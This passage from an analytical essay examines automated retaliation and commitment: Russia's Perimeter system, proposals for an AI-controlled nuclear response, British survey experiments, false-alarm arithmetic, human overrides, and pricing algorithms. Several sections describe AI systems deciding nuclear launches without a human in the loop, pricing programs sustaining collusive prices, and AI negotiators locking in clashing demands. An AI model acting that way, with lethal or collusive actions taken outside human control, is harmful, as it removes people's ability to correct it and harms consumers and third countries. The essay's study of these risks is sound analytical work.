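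Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority and the delivery of the order, but probably not the decision to launch. An American planner who knew this would still have had to guess what a few officers in a bunker would do after losing contact with Moscow.

The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, which makes it a poor example of a commitment aimed at an enemy. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who says Soviet officials were secretive by habit and feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system. He found a third reason more interesting, that they had built it partly to deter themselves. A leader who received an uncertain warning of an attack might feel he had to launch at once or lose the chance. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that an attack would be avenged even if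 it killed him.

In an interview with KPBS (2009), Thompson contrasts this secrecy with the American bombers that once stayed in the air around the clock. The United States told the Soviet Union about those flights to deter an attack.

Perimeter has since become public knowledge, and in the summer of 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev used it as a threat, referring to it by its nickname, the Dead Hand, in an online post directed at the United States. President Trump replied on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. One exchange of posts is weak evidence, but Medvedev's post didn't make Trump more cautious in public.

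The United States relied on people to guard against the same danger. Blair says American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

### The case for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, propose that the United States consider an automated response based on AI, because a president may not have time to understand an attack, choose a response and transmit an order. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles later cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. With an automated system, the president could choose responses in advance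 and let the AI detect the attack, select the appropriate response and give the order.

Lowther and McGiffin offer this as one of four options. The United States could also build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, adopt a policy of striking first if warned of one, or place fast missiles near its adversaries to push them into negotiating. They say their main concern isn't which option the country chooses. They also don't argue that a president would lose his nerve, so their 2019 proposal is not a case for commitment in Schelling's sense.

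Their sequel, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, comes closer. They suggest that a new president meet with advisers in peacetime, go through possible attacks and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system would either remind him of his choice (manual mode) or carry it out (automatic mode). In a crisis, he could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary he had done so.

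Perimeter had no such announcement. But a president who can switch to automatic mode can presumably switch back, and the adversary would have to take his word for which mode was on. Lowther and McGiffin also want several different algorithms to check each piece of data and to call in a human if they disagree. This would prevent some mistakes, but it would also give an attacker a reason to make the algorithms disagree.

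In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes that the new weapons have changed much. On a long flight, Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten coastal cities, but it can't reach the American nuclear command's headquarters in Nebraska. The danger from cruise missiles fired by submarines near Washington is real but not new. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where they would survive an attack on the capital.

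O'Brien also doubts that a machine could understand a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go, but in Go each side can see every piece. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and a war would begin to destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. O'Brien proposes cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, a presidential plane that can refuel in the air, and letters telling submarine commanders what to do if they lose contact with the government.

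These remedies answer the argument about time. A country with submarines at sea can retaliate even if it takes a day to decide, so it has little need for a machine that decides in six minutes. But submarines don't make it more believable that a leader would start a nuclear war over a small ally or a piece of conquered land. If automation has a distinct advantage, it should appear in threats of that kind.

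### Asking the British public and its members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested such a threat in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that the United Kingdom has promised to defend. All participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not say what would happen if it did.

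Participants then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO had done either. In the human version, he had given his military this order and would make the final decision himself. In the automated version, he had announced that AI systems would launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO didn't. They also said whether they would support crossing the line.

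The first study surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023, and about half of them read each version of the nuclear threat. For the second study, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited about 1,060 adults and removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024 they showed 117 members of parliament (MPs) both versions of this milder wording, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human one.

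| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults | About 1,060 adults | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line** | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| **Support for crossing the line** | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| **Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use** | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

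In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human version. In the second study, the effect on support was in the same direction but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Automation still made the threat more credible, by more than 13 points in a sample of over 1,000 citizens, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

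An explicit threat mattered whether or not a machine would carry it out. In the first study, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon was 35% with the vague warning and 56% with a nuclear threat. Support for crossing the line was 54% with the warning and 45% with the threat. Nuclear threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a state that makes them may face a better-armed opponent later. These shifts in opinion weren't significantly larger when the threat was automated.

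The MPs gave the most puzzling answers, because they were less willing to defy the automated threat than the human one but thought it hardly more likely to end in nuclear use. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the human threat, which left the decision to Putin, and 39.1% after the automated one.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can reason with, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to a machine. Neither explanation applies to the rival in the challenge game, which considers only the average result. But the second fits Tontrup and Sprigman's finding that participants used ChatGPT to share the blame for a selfish choice.

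The 9-percentage-point effect on MPs is also less certain than it looks. It comes from dividing them into those who would support crossing the line and those who wouldn't, and it amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. On the original seven-point scale, automating the threat moved the average answer by 0.18 points. Making the threat explicit had already moved it by 0.39.

Schwartz and Horowitz say they tested whether each difference for the MPs was greater than zero, which is a one-sided test that looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they registered their predictions in advance, but it makes a result easier to call significant. Testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double the probability of getting a difference this large by chance, from about 1% to 2% for the 9-point result and from about 4% to 8% for the result on the seven-point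 scale. The latter would no longer be significant by the usual 5% standard.

The wording may also have made the automated threat more effective. In that version, Putin makes an additional public announcement, and Schwartz and Horowitz themselves argue that leaders make threats more credible by staking their reputation on them in public. Participants also knew for certain that the machine existed and was on, which no real government would know. The war was imaginary, so an MP could tell a pollster that she would defy Putin without risking anything, or that she would abandon Estonia without having to explain this to an ally.

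The experiments are therefore fair evidence that ordinary people find an automated threat more credible if they are sure it is real, but weaker evidence that such a threat would make a government back down.

### What a false alarm costs

In the challenge game, the retaliation machine fired only if the rival challenged. A real machine can also fire by mistake. Suppose the rival always stays out, but there is a probability *f* that the machine retaliates anyway, at a cost of *C* to the principal. Without the machine, the rival would challenge and the principal would lose 5. The machine pays only if

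*f* × *C* < 5

If retaliation means a loss of 20, as in the original game, the chance of a false alarm has to be below 25%. If there is also a 10% chance that the rival challenges despite the machine, the limit falls to about 17%. A nuclear exchange would be a far greater loss relative to what the two sides are disputing. If that loss is 20,000, the chance of a false alarm has to be below 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

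This limit applies to the whole time the machine is on. Over a 30-day crisis, it allows a daily risk of about one in 120,000. A state can reduce the risk by keeping the machine off in peacetime, as Russia reportedly does with Perimeter. But the state would switch it on in a crisis, when Blair warns that an accidental launch becomes more likely.

A state with more to lose by conceding can accept a greater risk. If its loss from conceding were 500 instead of 5, the highest risk it could accept would rise from 0.025% to 2.5%. This supports Schwartz and Horowitz's view that a government losing a war may be the most tempted to automate.

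The calculation leaves out the rival's loss. In the original game, a successful challenge takes 5 from the principal and gives 5 to the rival, so their combined payoff doesn't change. In a false alarm, the principal loses 20 and the rival loses 10. If we count both sides, a machine that ever makes mistakes therefore does harm on average. A state that considers only its own interests can still find the machine worth having, and people in other countries would bear part of the risk.

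People also make mistakes about attacks, but they can catch a machine's mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that this was a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports an attack in one crisis out of 100. To stay below the limit of one in 4,000, the person or machine receiving the report would have to reject more than 39 out of 40 such warnings.

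AI might help by combining more data than a person can read in a few minutes. But developers have almost no examples of nuclear war to train a system on. Bad data can also produce wrong results even if every sensor works. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a Soviet program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and its results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

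An enemy could also tamper with the automated system. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who knew of a flaw in an opponent's nuclear command system exploited the flaw. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. A state that automates retaliation to look invulnerable may therefore give an enemy something new to attack.

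Perimeter required signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, so a false report of missiles in flight, like the one Petrov received, wouldn't have set it off. The machine in the Estonian scenario fires when it detects a single missile launch or the use of strike aircraft. A state can't use Perimeter's trigger to stop NATO from sending aircraft to Estonia, because no nuclear explosion would have occurred. To protect a conquest, the state needs a trigger that is much easier to set off by mistake.

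False alarms also weaken the threat itself, because a rival that might suffer retaliation anyway gains less by behaving well. Let *r* be the chance that the machine retaliates after a challenge. A challenge is worth 5 − 15*r* to the rival, while staying out now costs it 10*f* on average. The rival stays out only if

*r* > (1 + 2*f*) / 3

If *f* is 10%, *r* has to be above 40% instead of one third. When retaliation is far worse than anything the rival could gain, deterrence depends almost entirely on how much a challenge raises the probability of retaliation.

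By this measure, automation didn't strengthen the threat in the British surveys. The MPs thought crossing the line would raise the chance of nuclear use from 26.3% to 38.5% under the human threat, and from 28.2% to 39.1% under the automated one. Among the 800 adults, automation raised the perceived chance of deliberate and accidental use by about the same amount, and Russia seemed more dangerous to them whatever NATO did.

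Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the fear of an accident may itself persuade the target to back down. That fear could do so only if backing down would make an accident less likely, for example because Russia would then switch the machine off. If Russia meant to leave it on to guard its conquest, NATO would still face the risk of an accident after backing down.

### Proving that the machine is on

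The survey participants learned from intelligence agencies that the Russian system was real, but an actual rival would have to find out for itself. Horowitz made this point in *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article on autonomous weapons. He and Schwartz cite it for the argument that doubt about whether a system is on could weaken the threat. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a row of bombers, but they can't show whether a person or a program will give the order to fire. In the 1984 test, for example, American intelligence watched the missiles fly but learned nothing about who or what had launched them.

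Schwartz and Horowitz explain in their 2026 article why a state can't easily convince a rival that its retaliation is automated. It won't share the program's code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A company can let an outsider check which software its processor is running, but few governments would let an enemy check their nuclear command system that way. Leaders also dislike giving up control over important decisions, so a rival has reason to think they haven't.

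A state that benefits from being believed also has a reason to bluff. If the rival stays out, the bluffer loses nothing, while a state with a real machine still risks a false alarm. If the rival challenges, the bluffer can concede and lose 5, while the state with the machine loses 20. So whatever the rival does, a state is better off bluffing if the bluff is equally convincing. Koçkesen and Ok's tough agent carried no extra risk as long as nobody tested him, but a machine can misfire without being tested, so a rival should be more sceptical of a state that claims to have one.

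Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several ways a rival might come to believe that a real automated system exists. Spies or intercepted messages might confirm it. A leader who announces the system publicly puts his reputation at risk, and a state whose earlier claims have proved true will be believed more easily. A rival may also find the claim more plausible if it comes from an autocrat who distrusts his own generals or from a desperate government.

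If the rival would lose far more from a retaliatory nuclear strike than the 10 it loses in the challenge game, a chance of retaliation much smaller than one in three would be enough to deter it. But then a human leader's threat could also be enough, even with only a small chance that he would carry it out. Automation matters most when the rival is nearly sure that the leader would back down and has good evidence that the machine wouldn't let him.

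### Conventional and cyber retaliation

Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional threats to future research, though they expect most military uses of AI to be outside the nuclear field. The challenge game gives some idea of when automating such threats would help. If the principal would lose 4 by retaliating and 5 by conceding, a human would retaliate, so a machine would add nothing to the threat. If the principal would lose 10 by retaliating, a human would concede, but a machine could deter the rival even with an almost 50% chance of a false alarm.

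Automation therefore looks most useful when retaliating would cost a state somewhat more than giving in, but not so much that one mistake would be a catastrophe. For example, a state might program its drones to strike any base that fires on its ships. But the cost of retaliating depends on how the other side responds. If the strike started a larger war, the cost could be 1,000 instead of the anticipated 10, and the acceptable chance of a false alarm would fall from 50% to 0.5%.

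Cyber retaliation is harder to automate because the machine has to identify the attacker as well as detect the attack. Attackers can work through computers in other countries, so an automatic response could hit the wrong state. A third party that knew about the system could trigger it to start a fight between two other states. A state also can't easily prove that its threat is real, because showing a rival how the attack would work reveals which flaw to repair.

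Rivals have more chances to learn from experience how automated conventional and cyber systems respond than how nuclear ones do. States face minor intrusions far more often than nuclear attacks, and a rival could discover an automatic response by provoking it, much as a retailer learns how a competitor's pricing program behaves. Provoking an automated nuclear system could trigger a nuclear strike, so a rival might not get to test it twice.

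Armed forces also have practical reasons to automate conventional weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz support giving drones more autonomy, with safeguards, because a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam. A rival who sees such drones therefore can't conclude that their owner has committed to retaliating.

### Pledges, laws and talks

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. These are four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and Russia isn't among them.

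These commitments are political. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal, and called for a legally binding agreement with more nuclear powers. They also want each country to write the ban into its own law. The American defence act passed in December 2024 goes part of the way. It includes a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later Congress or president could set aside a statement of policy more easily than a ban with penalties.

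A treaty meant to rule out automated threats would have to require a human decision after the warning arrives. Even Perimeter, the most famous doomsday machine, might satisfy a rule that only required a person to authorise the launch, because there were officers in its bunker. Lowther and McGiffin could say that their system also respects human judgement, since the president would choose every response, though perhaps years before the attack.

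Any such treaty would face the same problem as the threat itself, because outsiders can't see whether a program or a person controls the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. They argue that a public promise would still make the consequences of breaking it worse, and that states could announce in advance that they would sanction anyone caught building an automated system. Such a promise also makes bluffing harder, because a leader who has signed a ban can't claim to have an automated system without also saying that he has broken the ban.

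The rules for other weapons are looser. A Pentagon directive revised in January 2023 requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that the main international initiatives do too little about autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise commanders, both of which could turn a conventional conflict into a nuclear one.

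Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 2023, a group of government experts has had instructions to draft elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block it. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly for further talks. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

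## Does a human override weaken the commitment?

Most government pledges about nuclear weapons would keep a person in the decision to launch. If that person can stop an automated threat from being carried out, a rival may expect her to do so. But an override doesn't always ruin the threat, because the rival must also consider the chance that nobody will use it.

### How much override a threat can survive

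In the challenge game, the rival stays out if the chance of retaliation is above one third. So if a human cancels the machine's retaliation with probability *h*, the threat works as long as *h* is below two thirds, which means it can work even when she is more likely than not to cancel. If the rival would lose *L* instead of 10 from retaliation, its expected payoff from a challenge is 5*h* − *L*(1 − *h*), so the threat works as long as *h* is below *L*/(*L* + 5).

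| Rival's loss if punished | Highest chance of cancellation that still deters |
|---|---|
| **10** | 66.7% |
| **100** | 95.2% |
| **1,000** | 99.5% |
| **10,000** | 99.95% |

If the human would cancel nine times in ten, a threat to inflict 10 units of harm carries an expected harm of only 1, which is too little to deter. Full automation would make that threat work. A threat of 1,000 units carries an expected harm of 100, which is enough to deter even if the human can cancel. By this calculation, full automation adds least to deterrence when the threatened harm is greatest.

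The obvious objection is that *h*, the chance that the human lets the punishment happen, depends on the harm it would do. A punishment that would ruin the rival would often ruin the principal too, so the human will almost certainly cancel it. In the original game, a principal with a working switch always presses it, so no threat deters, however large. If the rival's loss rises from 1,000 to 10,000, *h* can fall from 0.5% to 0.05% and the threat will still deter. If *h* falls further, the larger threat deters less than the smaller one. Nobody can measure chances this small, and a rival may treat them as zero.

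Even an official who wants to cancel an automated response may fail to do so. She may be unreachable or confused, or have only a minute to act, as American missile-defence operators did in 2003. If she would always want to cancel but has a 1% chance of failing to do so in time, a threatened loss of 1,000 still deters. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The British MPs surveyed by Schwartz and Horowitz didn't think restraint was nearly certain even when Putin had the final decision.

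A state that relies on the chance that an official will fail to stop the system in time needs the off switch to be unreliable, and needs its rival to know that. But once a challenge comes, the state has good reason to want the switch to work. The rival can make that more likely by challenging slowly, so that the official has days to act instead of a minute.

### Cars that always stop

A driver who sees a pedestrian in the road will nearly always brake. Most pedestrians still wait for a gap, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or too slow. If a pedestrian gains 5 units of utility by stepping out and loses a million if she is hit, she should wait whenever the chance that the driver fails to stop is above about one in 200,000. This supports the idea that a severe harm can deter people even when the other side will almost certainly relent.

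A cautious self-driving car removes most of that chance. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analyses the crossing as a game of chicken and argues that pedestrians will be able to step out with impunity because the cars will be programmed to avoid risk. Self-driving cars would then be slow in busy streets, which could discourage people from using them, and parts of cities might come to favour pedestrians.

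Such a car is as firmly committed to giving way as the retaliation machine is to retaliating. An override that let a passenger take over and drive on would help the car's owner, because pedestrians could no longer be sure the car would stop. But it would also make cars more dangerous, so a city that wanted traffic to move would probably use barriers or fines instead.

Millard-Ball's argument applies best to slow streets. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can't stop within a few metres, however cautious its software is, so a pedestrian who steps out just in front of it is like a striker in front of Schelling's moving train. Pedestrians also have to recognise a self-driving car and trust its sensors. Opponents can exploit an AI negotiator whose owner has told it to close every deal, just as pedestrians can exploit a car that always yields, but they can test the negotiator without risking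 their lives.

### When a pricing manager can step in

A human override weakens the retaliation machine's threat, but in Brown and MacKay's pricing example it weakens the owner's promise not to undercut her rival.

Leisten's *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans* (2024) presents one of the few models of pricing algorithms that include a manager's oversight. Such oversight would undo a commitment if the manager could change the price at will. By Brown and MacKay's figures, the manager would gain about 0.2 by undercutting the rival for one period, so the rival would have no reason to trust the promise.

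The commitment survives if stepping in would hurt the manager more than it would help him. In the example, time and trouble worth more than about 0.2 would be enough. This burden works like the penalty for overruling a central banker in Lohmann's scheme. *Algorithmic collusion*, a 2021 review, makes a similar point about the program itself, which can make threats credible even when they would be harmful to carry out, if changing the program is slow or expensive enough.

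Concern about later profits could also restrain the manager. Suppose the rival takes one undercut as proof that he will always undercut. It then lowers its price to 1.14 permanently, and the firm's profit falls from 1.21 to 0.82. The manager would gain about 0.2 once and lose about 0.4 in every later period. He does better leaving the program alone if he gives each period more than about a third of the weight he gives the one before it.

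The effect of an override also depends on which way the manager can move the price. If he can only raise it, he can't undercut the rival and the promise stands, but if he can only lower it, he can still undercut, which is what the rival fears.

Sometimes the human is a rival seller who never adopted a program. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which AI agents use strategies that are in equilibrium with one another and can keep prices high. One seller instead sets prices by hand and learns until no single fixed price would have done much better. Even one seller doing this can drive the price down. The price is sure to end up near the competitive level if there are many AI agents or if several sellers set prices by hand, but otherwise it may stay higher.

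This seems to conflict with Brown and MacKay's finding that a program can lead a rival who learns by trial and error to charge more. But their program follows a rule designed for that kind of rival, while the agents in the model by Collina and colleagues use strategies suited to other agents. Collina and colleagues also find that the nature of collusion changes when the agents take human sellers into account.

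### Full delegation against advice

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested how an override affects a program that is good at keeping prices high. Their 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam played in pairs, as firms selling the same product. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The cheaper firm sold to all 60 customers, who would pay up to 4, and firms with equal prices shared them. Everyone played five games with changing opponents, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

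The program had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms in simulations. It started with a price of 4 and stayed there as long as both firms charged 4. If either firm undercut, it charged 1 until both had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. An opponent always earned more in the long run by cooperating with it than by undercutting it. Participants practised against the program before the real games began.

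A third of the participants had no program. Another third could hand all their pricing to a program at the start of each game and couldn't take it back until the game ended. The rest could ask the program for advice, which they could override in every round.

| | No program | Full delegation | Advice with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used the program, first game** | – | 70% | 86% |
| **Used the program, last game** | – | 47% | 77% |
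| **Average market price, first game** | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| **Average market price, last game** | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Over the five games, between 45% and 86% of participants used the program, and more did so when they could override it. Only full delegation raised prices at first. By the last game, people without a program had learned to keep prices high, and both groups with access to one charged less. This last result is solid for the group that could override the program. It is less certain for full delegation, because the difference is statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler test that ranks groups of participants.

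When both firms fully delegated, cooperation held and the price stayed at 4. But after the first game, both firms did so in only about a quarter of pairs, and in about half, only one did. Many of the people who kept control undercut the program by charging 3, charged 1 in the next round to restart cooperation, and then undercut it again.

A person who did this earned 180 in one round and 30 in the next, or 105 on average, when she could have earned 120 every round by charging 4. The firm with the program would earn an average of 15 in theory, and earned about 21 in practice. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted to beat their opponents, even at a cost to themselves. The managers in the Berlin market had behaved similarly when they faced a sales bonus.

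The program's users couldn't renegotiate, and their opponents were fairly good at recognizing that they had delegated. On average, participants put the chance that their opponent had delegated at 81% when the opponent had and 38% when the opponent hadn't. The commitment met both of the usual conditions, but many people still didn't cooperate.

Delegating still raised a firm's earnings on average. Against an opponent who set prices by hand, a firm earned about 57 per round if it delegated and 50 if it did not. Against an opponent who delegated, it earned 120 if it delegated and 95 if it did not. But participants saw only their own results. In the first game, 59% of those who delegated and faced an opponent who set prices by hand earned less than the average for pairs in which neither delegated, which may be why so many gave up delegating.

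With an override, both firms took the program's advice in 62% to 72% of pairs, but the average price in those pairs was only about 2.5. When the program recommended 4, participants followed it 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game. Those who didn't follow it charged 2.2 less on average.

Participants also overrode the program's punishments. When it recommended a price of 1, between 32% and 43% of participants charged more. This leniency kept prices low, because the program kept recommending 1 until both firms charged it. In pairs where only one firm took advice, a punishment phase lasted about three rounds on average instead of the intended one. Even after the first such phase ended, participants followed the advice to return to a price of 4 only 37% of the time.

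The override also made the program harder to recognise. Participants put the chance that their opponent was using the program at 59% when the opponent was using it and 46% when they weren't. A rival learns a program's rule from the prices it produces, and can't learn it if a person keeps changing those prices.

The people who accept a program with an override may differ from those willing to give up control, so the gap between prices of 4 and 2.5 may partly reflect that difference rather than the override itself. But the average prices for the two whole groups differ in the same direction. The program also offered cooperation along with a brief punishment, so the experiment is better evidence about promises than about threats of serious harm.

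*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with the same program, in which participants could not choose whether to use it. Prices in two-firm markets stayed level or rose as more firms used the program. This suggests that the low prices in the later experiment had a lot to do with people's freedom to refuse or overrule the program.

Human control doesn't always lower prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), sellers used a dashboard like those on online platforms to write rules that then set their prices. The tools raised prices, and offering sellers only a tit-for-tat rule raised them further. A person can therefore fully control how a commitment is written without weakening it, as long as she leaves it alone afterwards.

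### How often do managers intervene?

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, a program sets most prices and managers can override it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profits. Managers can only lower a price, which is how they would break a promise not to undercut a rival. But Zalando's program relies mainly on demand forecasts, so the study doesn't show managers breaking a commitment to a rival.

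A second set of managers reviews the changes, but they look only at the overall level of discounts and approve or reject products in groups that can contain thousands. An outsider who heard that people supervise every price would overestimate how closely anyone checks each one.

Zalando had good reason to keep the override. In an experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden and colleagues blocked changes that a formula predicted would do badly, and profits rose. They then blocked all changes on a random selection from about 650,000 products in eight countries. Revenue fell, but profits didn't change significantly. Some evidence suggested that the changes predicted to do well had raised profits. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but random assignment makes the results more convincing than a comparison of products that managers had chosen.

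*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels where a program recommends room prices and a manager decides whether to change the current price. Managers changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommendations changed four times as often. When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time.

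Zalando's program changes prices unless somebody stops it, so the firm stays committed to the program's price when a manager is too busy to intervene. At the hotels, a price changes only if somebody approves it, and a busy manager leaves the firm committed to last month's price. In Brown and MacKay's terms, the hotels may have commitment but lack speed.

An override can also change the advice. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the program exaggerates its recommended changes by about 20% to get managers to act. They calculate that, compared with never changing prices, full delegation would cut the hotels' losses from wrong prices by 4% to 36%, while the existing arrangement cut them by only 1% to 2%. About 80% of the gain from delegating would come from changing prices more often. These are estimates from a model, but they give hotels a reason to take pricing decisions away from managers,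 apart from any effect on rivals.

### Correcting a mistake or changing one's mind

A human may override a machine to correct a mistake or because she no longer wants to do what it was built to do. The principal benefits when mistakes are corrected, but the rival is counting on the human to change her mind.

Suppose the retaliation machine has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, in which case the principal loses 20. With no override, the average loss is 2. A human who cancels 60% of retaliations, whatever their cause, reduces the average loss to 0.8, but the rival is then only just deterred. A human who catches 90% of false alarms and never stops a genuine retaliation reduces it to 0.2 without weakening the threat.

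A principal who has second thoughts can use the override and claim to be correcting an error. After a genuine challenge, each side gains 15 if the principal declares the alarm false, so the rival may even support the claim, perhaps by blaming a junior officer or calling its attack an accident. If investigators later exposed half of all false excuses, the penalty for making one would have to be more than 30 to deter it. The principal would also have to be unable to pardon the official who made the excuse.

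Even an honest official would have difficulty deciding whether to override the machine. If the threat works, challenges are rare and nearly every alarm is false. With a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a genuine challenge, only about one alarm in 11 is genuine. An official who knows nothing else should assume that the machine is wrong and cancel its response, and a rival who understands this can challenge safely.

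She therefore needs a second source of evidence. Suppose it confirms 99% of genuine challenges and only 1% of false alarms. If it confirms an alarm, the chance that the alarm is genuine rises to about 91%. So an override meant only for mistakes is most believable where the facts are easy to check. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but Petrov had to judge a report of missiles in flight, and the victim of a cyberattack may not know for weeks who carried it out.

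Companies can sometimes define in advance which prices would be mistakes. Garcia and colleagues say that some suppliers let their pricing software change prices within a set range but require a human to approve any price outside it. Such a rule would have caught the $24 million book on Amazon. It would also preserve a commitment to a high price if the human couldn't change prices within the range. Zalando's program has built-in limits on discounts and weekly price changes, which can prevent some errors without an override.

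Zalando's formula for judging managers' changes would be less suitable because it favours changes that look profitable, and undercutting looks very profitable to a firm that has promised not to undercut its rival. A filter meant to protect a commitment has to depend on whether the program has misread the situation, not on how much the firm would gain by departing from its rule.

### Reaching the person with the switch

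A rival has a reason to target the official who holds the override. In the challenge game, cancellation is worth 15 to the rival, so it should be willing to spend up to 15 on bribing, threatening or deceiving her. A more severe threat can deter even when cancellation is likely, but it also makes her a more valuable target. If retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000 for the rival, cancellation is worth 1,005 to it, and raising the chance that she cancels from 99% to 99.6% would be enough to stop the threat from deterring it. Schelling's time lock protected bank staff from this kind of pressure.

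How a rival would treat the person overseeing the machine depends on what happens if she does nothing. If the machine retaliates unless she stops it, the rival wants her alive, easy to reach and aware of the consequences of retaliation. If it retaliates only with her approval, the rival would rather kill her or cut her off. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to counter that danger.

The principal could divide the override among several people. Suppose three officials decide independently, and each would cancel a genuine retaliation half the time and recognise a false alarm 90% of the time.

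| Who has to agree to cancel | Chance of cancelling a genuine retaliation | Chance of stopping a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one official** | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| **Any two** | 50% | 97.2% |
| **All three** | 12.5% | 72.9% |

If any one of the three officials can cancel, the original threat fails, because the chance of cancellation is above two thirds. If all three have to agree to cancel, the threat works, but more than a quarter of false alarms are not cancelled. Requiring two does reasonably well on both counts. These figures depend on the officials judging separately. If they sit in the same room or watch the same screens, one good deception could persuade all of them.

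If a supplier knows that a manager can approve exceptions to an AI negotiator's limit, it will usually try to reach her before conceding anything. The company could let her correct a wrong quantity or delivery date but give her no power over the price. The supplier would then gain little by reaching her, unless it could persuade her that the price was a typing error.

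## What happens when both sides hand over, and what could limit the harm?

An override lets a principal correct her own machine, but if her rival has one too, both machines can follow their instructions exactly and still leave both principals worse off. The copper owners who each hired an aggressive manager lost some profit this way. Mutual delegation can fail more suddenly if the two sides' commitments clash, if each side's rule keeps triggering the other's, or if one error sets off both machines.

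### Locking in before looking

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, gives an example of incompatible commitments. Two AIs are competing for the same resource, and each can hand the negotiation to a successor that will always demand 60% of it. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit to demanding 60% before either finds out.

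Suppose each AI would accept 40% if it knew that the other had already committed. If each commits at a random moment within an hour, and verification takes six minutes, they clash 19% of the time. One-minute verification would cut this to about 3%. But whoever commits first gets the larger share, so both have a reason to hurry. If both now commit at random within the first ten minutes, the chance of a clash returns to 19%, so faster verification helps only if the two sides don't speed up to match.

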